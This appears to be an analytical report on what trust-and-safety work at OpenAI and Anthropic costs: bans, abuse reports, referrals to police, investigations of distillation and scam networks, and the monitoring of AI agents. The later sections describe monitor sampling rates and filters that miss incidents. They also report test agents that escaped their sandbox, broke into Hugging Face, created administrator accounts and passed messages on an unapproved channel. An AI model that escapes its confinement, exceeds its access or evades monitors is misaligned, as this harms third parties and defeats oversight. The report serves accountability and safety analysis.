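The grounds for a ban have also changed. In August 2025, Anthropic described its bans as enforcement of its usage policy, which covers abuses such as malware and fraud. By January 2026, it had added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its list of supported countries. The total can now include people who logged in from an unsupported country as well as people who wrote ransomware. This change may have contributed to the doubling in late 2025. It can't by itself explain the eightfold rise that followed, because Anthropic described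 the grounds in the same words for both periods.

### Reports of child sexual abuse

Both companies send reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, called CyberTipline reports, to NCMEC. OpenAI's series covers the first half of each of three years.

| January–June | OpenAI's CyberTipline reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
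| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

The number of reports rose 79-fold from 2024 to 2025. In August 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that the app had four times as many weekly users as a year earlier, so reports per user had risen about twentyfold. In *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila explained the increase by saying that the company had invested towards the end of 2024 in its capacity to review and act on reports, to keep pace with "current and future user growth". She also mentioned new products that accepted image uploads and its products' growing popularity.

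If extra capacity explains much of the increase in OpenAI's count after 2024, the low 2024 count partly reflects how little the company could process, and higher spending was at least as much a cause of the increase as a result of it. OpenAI would also have paid for some of this capacity before the users arrived, as expected with a stepped cost.

Part of the 79-fold rise may come from a change in how OpenAI files reports. The number of pieces of content, which Briefly's summary of the same article gives for 2024, rose only 23-fold, so OpenAI may have begun to send separately what it had previously grouped together. According to a note with the 2025 figures, OpenAI can report the same user or image more than once, and the total includes supplemental reports, which add information on especially serious cases. Reports also cover written requests, since OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual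 exploitation & abuse* (2025) commits the company to reporting both uploads and requests.

From 2025 to 2026, reports and pieces of content both rose by 69%, which is much closer to ordinary growth in use. If ChatGPT kept adding users at roughly its earlier pace, reports per user may even have fallen. OpenAI's trust and transparency page doesn't give user numbers alongside its reports. The company does publish European figures for ChatGPT's search feature, and Travel Tomorrow reported that average monthly users rose from 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025 to 120.4 million in the six months to September. But many of the new search users probably already used ChatGPT, so this increase would exaggerate the growth of the whole product.

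If reports took ten minutes each on average, OpenAI would have needed about 15 people in the first half of 2025 and 25 a year later. The time per report varies widely. A match with a known image may take moments to confirm, but staff investigate further when they find evidence that a child is still being abused. OpenAI does not publish how many of its reports are of each kind.

Anthropic's numbers are smaller, and harder to compare over time because the unit changed. It reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. For the first half of 2026, it instead counted reports, of which there were 15,079. If each report contained one piece of content, the amount of content tripled from the previous half-year, but at 3.4 pieces per report, OpenAI's average in early 2024, it rose tenfold.

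Anthropic's detection changed during the same period. In August 2025 the company mentioned only hash matching, and by January 2026 it had added classifiers. Reported content rose eightfold from the first half of 2025 to the second while bans only doubled, so better detection probably explains some of the difference. In the first half of 2026, hash matching still accounted for 12,614 reports, or 84%, so most of the increase came from the kind of detection that requires the least judgement. The classifier for new material led to 2,018 reports, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or an immediate danger to a child. Anthropic does not explain the remaining 254.

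A better detector can also reduce work without changing the published count. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced an image classifier that in early tests sent 48% fewer images to reviewers and found about as many abusive ones, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. If 100 flagged images used to contain 30 abusive ones, reviewers would now find the same 30 by checking 52 images. OpenAI would send NCMEC the same number of reports, so the total wouldn't show that reviewers had about half as many images to check.

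Rule changes can affect the totals in the same way. In September 2025, OpenAI's policy was to ban and report any user who tried to generate or upload such material. The November announcement introduced a warning and a 24-hour suspension for people whose prompts the system flags, with longer restrictions or account closure for repeated violations, as The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) also reported. If OpenAI now suspends some people it would previously have banned, bans will fall even if just as many people break the rules.

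NCMEC's totals show that report counts can be a poor measure of customers' behaviour. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI for the year. An article from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, gives 67,000 for 2024, so the number rose about 22-fold. But more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned the data it uses to train AI models. Cleaning training data is a development cost, not an operating one. CIS also found that companies mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form.

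Nor does every report involve the same care. NCMEC lists companies that sent at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out, in more than half of them, the information needed to work out where the offence took place. Amazon's AI division, X.AI and Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, were all on the list. An incomplete report is presumably cheaper to file and counts just as much, but it leaves the work of locating the offender to others. (NCMEC noted that Amazon and X.AI had improved considerably in early 2026.)

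### Requests from governments

Government requests for user data are much rarer. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for account details, 75 for content such as conversations, and 10 emergency requests. The total rose about 2.6-fold in the next six months, from 309 to 794. These numbers exclude US national security requests, which OpenAI may disclose only in broad ranges.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 requests from authorities for account details, 62 of the 75 for content and one of the 10 emergency requests. Refusing a request also takes a lawyer's time, possibly more than granting it.

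Anthropic has received far fewer requests, with one in the second half of 2024, none in the first half of 2025 and 29 in the second half of 2025. Seven of those 29 only asked it to preserve data. If each request took five hours, a figure made up for illustration, OpenAI's 794 requests would occupy fewer than five people, and Anthropic's 29 would take one person about a month. Requests are growing fast, but from such a low base that the growth has little effect on the total cost of trust and safety.

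### Staff numbers

A count of staff would reflect spending better than any of these totals. The EU's reporting templates include a table for the number of human moderators, which the largest platforms complete, but the written overviews that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their EU data don't include a headcount. OpenAI's filing also covers only people in the EU, and Anthropic's covers only certain features of Claude.ai, so neither describes the company's worldwide operation.

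OpenAI's explanatory notes give another reason not to estimate staff from the number of actions in its filing. One piece of content can lead to several actions, and the company records warnings under suspensions. Its speed figures don't help much either, because a median of zero hours can mean anything from one to 30 minutes, and the time to a decision includes any wait in a queue.

Much better staff figures come from Australia. In October 2025, its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, questioned four makers of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, emotional support or romance. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* gives the number of trust-and-safety staff each company had on September 30, 2025, and the number of reports from the previous three months that it confirmed as breaches of its terms. The table adds up the reports on pornography,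 child sexual exploitation and self-harm.

| Service | Trust-and-safety staff | Confirmed reports, July–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | 5,333 |
| Chai | 6.5 | 540 |
| Chub AI | 0 | 47 |
| Nomi | 0 | 4 |

Character.AI's 37 people included 11 contracted moderators, five moderators on its own payroll, and five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety; the other 16 had other roles. The 16 contracted and in-house moderators therefore averaged about 333 confirmed reports each in three months, or five per working day. Five reports would not fill a day even if each took an hour, so unless the team had a lot of spare time, most of its work came from elsewhere, presumably from unfounded reports, software flags and appeals. Confirmed user reports would therefore be a bad way to estimate the team's workload.

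Of the 37 people on Character.AI's trust-and-safety team, 16 were moderators. If use doubled and the company had to double its moderators but nobody else, the team would grow to 53, or by 43%. This suggests that a sizeable part of trust-and-safety labour is closer to a fixed cost than a variable one, although this is a single snapshot of a fairly small company, and engineers and policy staff may also have more to do as a product grows.

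eSafety nevertheless considered Character.AI's team limited, given how many people reportedly used the service. The ratio of staff to users describes what a company chose to pay for, which may be much less than what the work required.

The zeros for Chub AI and Nomi do not mean that safety cost them nothing. Nomi said its seven employees spent time on safety, though none was dedicated to it. But both companies also looked for much less. Neither checked inputs and outputs across all the models behind its service, and Chub AI did not look for prompts about self-harm. All 47 of Chub AI's confirmed reports concerned drawings and came from trusted flaggers, which are outside organisations with recognised expertise.

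The same behaviour can also produce different counts at different companies. When Character.AI detected prompts seeking new child abuse material, it did not report them to NCMEC or ban or suspend the users, though it did ban or suspend users when the chatbot's answers contained such material. In the same months, OpenAI treated prompts seeking such material as grounds for both a ban and a report.

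Nomi's four confirmed reports are therefore not evidence that its users were better behaved than Character.AI's. If Nomi hired moderators and screened every message, its counts would probably rise sharply, as OpenAI's did after it expanded its capacity for review.

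## Cases of human review and abuse investigation

A single ban can take a lot of staff time. In June 2025, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do about one ChatGPT account. The company closed the account, and eight months later the user carried out one of the worst mass shootings in Canada's history.

### Tumbler Ridge

Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, and an automated system flagged her account. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

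A reviewer can usually tell from the messages whether someone has broken a rule. Predicting whether that person will hurt anybody takes more work, because the messages are only part of the evidence. OpenAI's test at the time was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

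Accounts of the debate come from the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays an estimate that a dozen employees took part. Some saw the messages as a sign of real violence to come and wanted to alert the authorities, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a later Journal report. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and the company banned the account without contacting the police.

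On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home and six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI staff contacted the police after the attack. Once her name was public, they found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which the company's system for catching returning offenders had missed.

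No one can say whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. OpenAI told CityNews that it avoids over-enforcement because of privacy and because an unannounced police visit can be distressing.

OpenAI's staff disagreed about when to refer a case to the police. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, people from investigations, operations, product policy and legal went through about 10 cases to settle the criteria. OpenAI was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint. The investigators wanted to refer far more, and the legal team argued for more privacy.

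In one case, OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who had role-played a shooting at his own school in detail, and its employees know of no violence he has committed since. It would be hard to write a rule that identified Van Rootselaar's account in advance but excluded the Texas teenager's.

OpenAI loosened its criteria, though apparently before the shooting. In a letter dated February 26, O'Leary wrote that the company had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine them. The new criteria recognize that a user may pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a means or a time. She wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect but got no answer.

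If the new criteria were in force by the end of 2025, OpenAI spent some weeks or months with a standard that would have caught a case it had already closed. O'Leary doesn't mention any review of old bans. Such a review would add to the cost of raising a standard, because staff might need to reread any case they had dismissed under the old rules.

In response to the shooting, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, improve its detection of people who return after a ban, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. All of these need continuing staff time. The cost of police contacts also depends on how many countries ask for them, regardless of how many users each country has.

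### From 30 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave no breakdown.

The Journal's figure of 15 to 30 referrals a year, or about four to eight a quarter, gives a rough baseline. The new rate is at least 27 times as high and may be more than 50 times as high. Even if the use of ChatGPT doubled, referrals per user rose at least thirteenfold. The comparison could be misleading, because the Journal's figure comes from anonymous sources, OpenAI is under pressure to look vigilant, and the two figures may not count the same kinds of case. But different definitions are unlikely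 to explain the whole increase. OpenAI's looser criteria are the obvious explanation, perhaps together with better detection.

The referrals can't cost very much. If each took 20 hours of staff time, 200 of them would keep fewer than ten people busy for the quarter. Most of the expense probably comes from cases that staff consider but do not refer. If the dozen employees who debated Van Rootselaar's account each spent two hours on it, that case took 24 hours of staff time and produced no referral.

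Lowering the threshold for referral creates more borderline cases even when traffic is flat, because mildly alarming conversations are much more common than very alarming ones. Borderline cases need the most thought, and each now takes longer to dismiss. When a referral required signs of credible and imminent planning, a reviewer could often stop after finding no target, means or time. Under the flexible criteria, a case without these may still warrant referral, so the reviewer has to look at earlier conversations or ask an expert.

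A company that wants to refer cases that are less explicit may also have to make its classifiers more sensitive, since staff can't assess unflagged conversations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software flags 10,000 conversations a month for possible violence. Reading one takes 10 minutes, and investigating one takes five hours. Reviewers send 1% of the flags for investigation under a strict test and 10% under a flexible one. In the last column of the table, the company also makes its software more sensitive, which triples the flags but only doubles the investigations because the extra flags are weaker.

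| | Strict test | Flexible test | Flexible test, more sensitive software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags read per month | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Investigations per month | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Hours of work | 2,167 | 6,667 | 15,000 |
| Full-time staff (140 hours a month) | 15 | 48 | 107 |

The workload rises about sevenfold even though the number of messages stays the same. Practice could offset some of this increase, but slowly. At a learning rate of 20%, it would take about five doublings of experience to bring the 48 people in the middle column back to around 15. If staff learn mainly by reading flags, which still arrive at the old rate, a team with one year's experience would need another 31 years to reach that point. If they learn mainly from in-depth investigations, which now arrive ten times as fast, it would need about three more years.

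OpenAI has not published how many flags the flexible criteria leave open, and much depends on that number. It plans to issue its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. If OpenAI published the number of investigations alongside the number of referrals, a real figure could replace the invented 10%.

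OpenAI is also trying to intervene with less human effort. Its October announcement described automated ways to end a conversation when someone appears to fixate on violence. If this happens repeatedly, the company may temporarily suspend the account, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. Ending a conversation costs almost nothing and might reduce the number of cases that reach a reviewer, although some suspended users will appeal.

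Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued for openness about how AI companies make referral decisions rather than more reports to the police. Referrals also burden people outside the company, since the police pay for the visit and an innocent user suffers distress. A company that counted only its own spending would refer too many cases, because passing a doubtful one to the police can be cheaper than investigating it properly.

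Legal pressure is pushing OpenAI towards more reporting, because one missed case can now cost a company far more than many unnecessary investigations. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven lawsuits. British Columbia sued in September 2026, asking OpenAI to pay for rebuilding the school and for mental health services. Eight US states sued in October over alleged harm to users, particularly teenagers.

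In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a consultant's blog post, Brinsa (2026) counts two voluntary reports that Anthropic made to the police within six weeks, one of them about a user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. He found no published threshold for making either report. The two known cases can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's 200, because Anthropic may have made other reports that never became public.

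### Three campaigns to copy Claude

A violent conversation can look alarming by itself, but in organised abuse each conversation may look ordinary, so investigators have to find the connection between many of them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that the company attributes to three rival AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic forbids rivals to do it with Claude and doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic says the three laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

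A typical request asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. A reviewer who saw only one such request would have rightly dismissed it as harmless in seconds. The evidence of abuse was that tens of thousands of variations arrived through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic's investigators first had to show that the accounts were linked. In DeepSeek's case, they found shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. They then had to determine what the accounts were for, since a large business might also send repetitive requests from many accounts. The requests focused on abilities that are valuable for training a model, such as coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. Some requests had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, producing grades that can be used to train another model.

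Finding out who was responsible took different work in each case. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It matched technical details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's published product plans. Other companies had sometimes seen the same people on their own platforms. Anthropic says it is highly confident, but no outsider has access to all of the evidence.

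The number of exchanges in a campaign is a poor guide to how much human investigation it needs. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek for just over 150,000, about 1%. Yet DeepSeek's campaign needed its own investigation, and Anthropic traced it to individual people. Once investigators know what connects the accounts in a network, software can do most of the work of adding another thousand to the list.

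Some of the work has lasting value. Anthropic built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to recognise patterns typical of distillation, and tools to detect coordination across large numbers of accounts. It shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. The match between MiniMax's traffic and its product plans, by contrast, helps identify only MiniMax.

Even the reusable parts of an investigation may become less useful over time. The laboratories bought access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. As long as accounts are cheap to open, the number of bans Anthropic has to issue depends on how many accounts the reseller opens. Anthropic responded by tightening its checks on education,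 security research and start-up accounts, which resellers had often exploited. This makes new accounts harder to obtain, but it also means more checks on honest students and researchers.

A product launch can quickly create new work for abuse investigators. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Investigators following the campaign had to track this new target the next day, regardless of how many customers Anthropic had.

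This case is unusual because the company was itself the main victim. Anthropic has its own commercial reason to pursue competitors who copy its product, without pressure from regulators or bereaved families, even though the accounts presumably brought in some revenue. It also cites the campaigns in support of restrictions on exporting advanced chips, which gave it a political reason to publicize them.

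### Scams and an influence operation

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that very likely operated from Cambodia. Its members used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for investment, romance and gambling frauds, and to pose as police officers demanding fines. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp and later shared further information with other companies and the authorities, so one company's investigation can create work for others.

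The investigators had to connect accounts used for quite different frauds. A classifier trained to recognise romance scams might miss a fake police fine. The accounts shared behaviours such as inventing people and forging documents, and OpenAI has found the same three stages in many scams: contacting the target, provoking an emotion, and extracting money. Knowledge of these patterns remains useful when scammers change their story, more so than a list of suspicious phrases would.

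The harm was harder to establish. The scammers' messages suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets and that some victims had lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify this because victims mostly lose their money through messaging apps and bank transfers, which it can't see. This matters little for a ban, but police who wanted to return the money would need much more evidence.

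Some of the people using the accounts may themselves have been victims. OpenAI found records of workers' debts and fines, and conversations that referred to detention and escape attempts. These fit public reports of criminal groups that trap workers in scam compounds, but OpenAI could not determine any one person's situation. A reviewer who only has to decide whether an account is being used for fraud can then close it, but the review takes longer if the company also feels responsible for a user who may be held captive.

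OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two more scams that very likely came from Cambodia. One posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, and had departments and daily reports on how much to take from each victim. To follow it, investigators had to understand messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. Some scammers made the investigation easier by giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

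The other scam used at least six fake law firms to offer to recover fraud victims' money. Much of the evidence lay outside ChatGPT. Investigators found street addresses that did not appear to exist, a website imitating the FBI's complaints centre, and no bar licences for the firms. These checks take time, and investigators must repeat them for each new set of fake lawyers.

The same report describes an influence operation that OpenAI uncovered through a single account. The user, who had links to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user also had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT and was part of a much larger effort to silence critics, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's investigators then searched public sources and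 found activity that matched the user's descriptions.

After the refusal, OpenAI still had to work out who the user was and whether the claims were true, which can be a lot of work for one ban. If each investigation took 400 hours, an invented figure, Anthropic's three copying campaigns would have taken 1,200 hours, or three minutes for each of the 24,000 accounts. Investigating OpenAI's Chinese operator would have taken 400 hours for one account, or 8,000 times as long per ban. A company could therefore report a steep fall in its cost per ban because it had caught a larger network.

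Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the hours or cost of its investigations, and each chooses which cases to describe, probably favouring successes. OpenAI's threat reports describe networks that it found and disrupted, but the public learned about its handling of the Tumbler Ridge account from the Wall Street Journal, as The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* notes. Investigations that produced no result also cost money, but company reports and news coverage rarely mention them.

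### Volume, opponents and the standard of care

The work of first reviewing flags clearly grows with usage, but the number of organised campaigns is less affected by it. Only a limited number of AI laboratories have a reason to copy Claude, and they would have that reason even if Anthropic had half as many customers. However, more customers give a campaign more traffic to hide in, and a more popular product may attract opponents who previously ignored it.

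For organised abuse, the number of capable opponents and their persistence seem to matter more than the amount of use. OpenAI's first published scam case, in early 2025, came from Cambodia, as did others in October 2025, February 2026 and July 2026. These may well be different groups, but the need for investigation has continued even as investigators have gained experience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned after being disrupted. Its members appeared to be using ChatGPT together with other companies' models, so no single company could see everything they did.

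Investigators' experience probably makes similar cases cheaper. Someone who has studied five scam networks should recognise a sixth sooner, and investigators can use technical indicators from one case to start another. But a company may spend the time it saves on finding networks it used to miss. The cost per investigation would then fall while the team stayed the same size or grew.

The standard of care, meaning how much a company thinks it must do about a given risk, has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence is thin. OpenAI's referrals rose at least 27-fold in little more than a year, which no plausible growth in the number of users or would-be attackers could explain. A company can raise or lower its standard in one meeting, and at OpenAI, concern for privacy kept referrals low until recently. But after a mass shooting and a series of lawsuits, a company seems very unlikely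 to announce that it will examine fewer threats.

A higher standard raises spending once, and later growth in use multiplies the higher amount. In the example with 10,000 flags, the standard raises the number of people needed from 15 to 107. If use then doubles and the standard stays the same, the company needs about 214 people before any savings from practice, compared with 30 under the old standard. Practice can reduce both figures at the same rate, but the new standard would still require about seven times as many people. A forecast based on a few years of falling costs per case would miss that difference if the standard didn't change in those years.

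## Monitoring AI agents and responding to incidents

A reviewer might need ten minutes to read a flagged conversation. An agent that spends two hours fixing a program can leave a record of 400,000 tokens, or about 300,000 words, containing its reasoning, the commands it ran and their full output. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 20 hours to finish it.

Companies use other AI models to read nearly all the records of what AI agents do. A monitoring model checks each record for signs that the agent deceived its user, destroyed data or accessed something without permission. The cost of reading a record once is roughly proportional to its length, whether or not the agent did anything wrong. People see only a small part of what the monitor flags.

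### A worked example of monitoring costs

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The agent writes a quarter of these tokens, and the rest come from files, web pages and test results. The prices in this example are invented: $25 per million tokens for writing, $5 per million for reading new text, and $0.50 per million for rereading text already processed and stored. Before each step, the agent rereads the record so far, which adds up to about 40 million tokens over the task. The task costs the company about $24, of which about $20 is for rereading.

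The table gives the cost of a monitor that runs at the same prices, ignoring the few words it takes to write a verdict.

| What the monitor reads | Average cost per task | Share of the agent's cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole record, once at the end | $2.00 | 8% |
| The whole record, for one task in four | $0.50 | 2% |
| The record so far, after every step | $22 | 92% |
| The record so far, after a quarter of the steps | $6.90 | 29% |
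| The record so far, after one step in 500 | $0.40 | 2% |

Checking the record of an AI agent's actions once, at the end of a task, costs little, but by then the agent may have done damage such as deleting a database. A monitor that checks the full record after every step can stop the next action, but it nearly doubles the computing bill. Checking only the latest steps would cost less, though it could miss a harmful plan carried out over many steps.

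Longer tasks make monitoring look cheaper relative to the agent. If the task takes 400 steps, a single reading costs $4, but the agent's rereading grows so much that its own bill rises to about $88. The monitor's share falls from 8% to under 5% while the company pays twice as much for monitoring each task. (Agents often condense their old notes, which would weaken this effect.)

A monitor at a fifth of the price would cut the cost of a single reading to $0.40. OpenAI seems to do roughly the opposite. In the LessWrong discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter who appears to be the post's OpenAI author favours monitoring mainly with the company's most powerful models for now, and says that several monitors check every record. Three full readings at the example's prices would cost 25% as much as the agent itself.

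### How much of their own agents' work the companies monitor

Both companies use agents heavily for their own programming and research, and they have published more about monitoring these agents than about monitoring customers' agents. Anthropic gave its sampling rates in an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a limited release. One monitor reads all the reasoning and output from the most common agent software. A second monitor also reads the material the agent was working from. It covers 25% of the exchanges in which the most common agent software takes an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of everything.

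Suppose an agent does something harmful and ten steps remain at which the second monitor might sample the record. The monitor has a 94% chance of reading the harmful action if its sampling rate is 25% per step, but only a 2% chance if the rate is 0.2%.

The second monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it read, and further software removed 95% of those flags. A million monitored exchanges would produce 10,000 flags, of which 500 would remain. Software summarises the most worrying of the remaining cases, and researchers read about 50 records a week.

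This filtering saves a lot of labour but misses some real cases. When Anthropic planted five test records in a day's traffic, the filter forwarded four. It also dropped two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the first stage had flagged both.

Four months later, researchers were still reading about 50 records a week, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is's summary of the company's next report. A fixed quota keeps the cost of human review flat as agents do more work, but it also shrinks the share of that work a person sees. If Anthropic's agents did twice as much work in August as in April, that share halved.

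The human workload at OpenAI seems similar, based on its early figures. IT Brief UK reported that the company had monitored tens of millions of records from its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, which safety and security staff received, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is about 46 alerts a week, many of them from deliberate tests. If each took an hour, two people could have handled them all. At the example's price of $2 a record, computing would have cost $20 million for every 10 million records, though most real records are probably much shorter and would cost less.

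Neither system covered everything the companies' agents did. OpenAI had focused on coding agents and paid less attention to research, including the training and testing of new models. Anthropic's main monitoring pipeline left out most tests and reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks), although a separate system monitored that training.

ai.rud.is also describes an employee at Anthropic whose use of agents the company neither logged nor monitored. One of those agents deleted a large number of jobs, apparently by mistake. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, and they could not fully establish what the agent had been trying to do, since there was no record to read. Skipping the monitoring had saved a little computing and made the later investigation harder.

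OpenAI aims to expand its monitoring to every workload in which a model has access to tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. In the worked example, monitoring every task instead of one in four quadruples the monitoring bill, even if use does not grow.

### Monitoring customers' agents

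Customers can do part of the checking themselves. OpenAI recommends that they use its coding agent, Codex, in "auto-review" mode, where a second model checks any action that needs extra permission before the agent carries it out. The second model can block the action or prompt the user to confirm it. The time users spend judging these actions doesn't appear in OpenAI's accounts.

Auto-review also uses much less computing than a monitor that reads every step, because it checks only actions that need extra permission. In the example, if 20 of the 200 steps needed extra permission and the reviewer read the whole record so far each time, it would cost about $4 a task, or 17% of the agent's bill.

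Misuse by customers is harder to catch this way, because the user may want the harmful action to go ahead. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic caught several attacks only by comparing many requests over time, including some in which the attacker used a customer's stolen account against that customer.

Anthropic is therefore moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. Storage is fairly cheap. The larger cost may be lost business, because some customers pay for Anthropic to keep none of their data. According to ai.rud.is, heavily regulated customers will probably object.

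### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it never intended to release. The agents left the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that the agents had been looking for solutions to their test exercises.

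Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On Sunday, July 19, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, and by the next day staff had connected it to the break-in.

Responders began containing the incident within hours. They removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI cut off most of the test environment's outside connections and began to rebuild a compromised group of computers, along with its database and storage. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 they found another version still running and shut that down too.

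Staff then had to find out why it had happened. OpenAI used AI models to search millions of records from past training and tests for similar behaviour. At the example's rate of $2 a record, each million records would cost $2 million. The size of the search depended on how much the company had trained and tested its models, not on how many people used ChatGPT.

OpenAI also paid for outside help. Its lawyers brought in specialists including the security company CrowdStrike. Staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, examined the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report working at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. They therefore spent at most 18 working days there between them, though they must have spent many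 more on the 91-page report.

OpenAI asked them to limit their review to July 7–13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the unapproved message board that week, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood. METR acknowledged in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Two months' work by the same three people would total about 126 working days, seven times the 18.

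OpenAI's disclosure took more than a month, from the first announcement on July 21 through updates on July 29 and August 26 (OpenAI, 2026). During that time, its staff gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference and wrote a 37-page technical report. They also worked with the maker of the software that the agents had exploited, which had to reproduce and fix the faults. Hugging Face conducted its own investigation and replaced stolen credentials, so some of the response cost fell on companies that had done nothing to cause the incident.

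On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. This may have been the most expensive part of the response, but it is also the hardest to price. OpenAI could use the computers for other models, so it mainly lost time on a line of research.

Some of the new spending is permanent. OpenAI now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work, so a false alarm that takes longer to resolve can interrupt an experiment.

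Keeping one person available around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or just over five full-time staff each working 140 hours a month. Keeping one person from each of the three teams available would take about 16 staff. The real number is probably much lower, because people on call can do other work or sleep until an alert arrives. On-call staffing is a stepped cost, which the company pays even in a month without alerts.

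OpenAI had earlier chances to respond at lower cost. A team noticed unapproved messages between agents in late May. On June 27 a security alert led to an investigation, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. They rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

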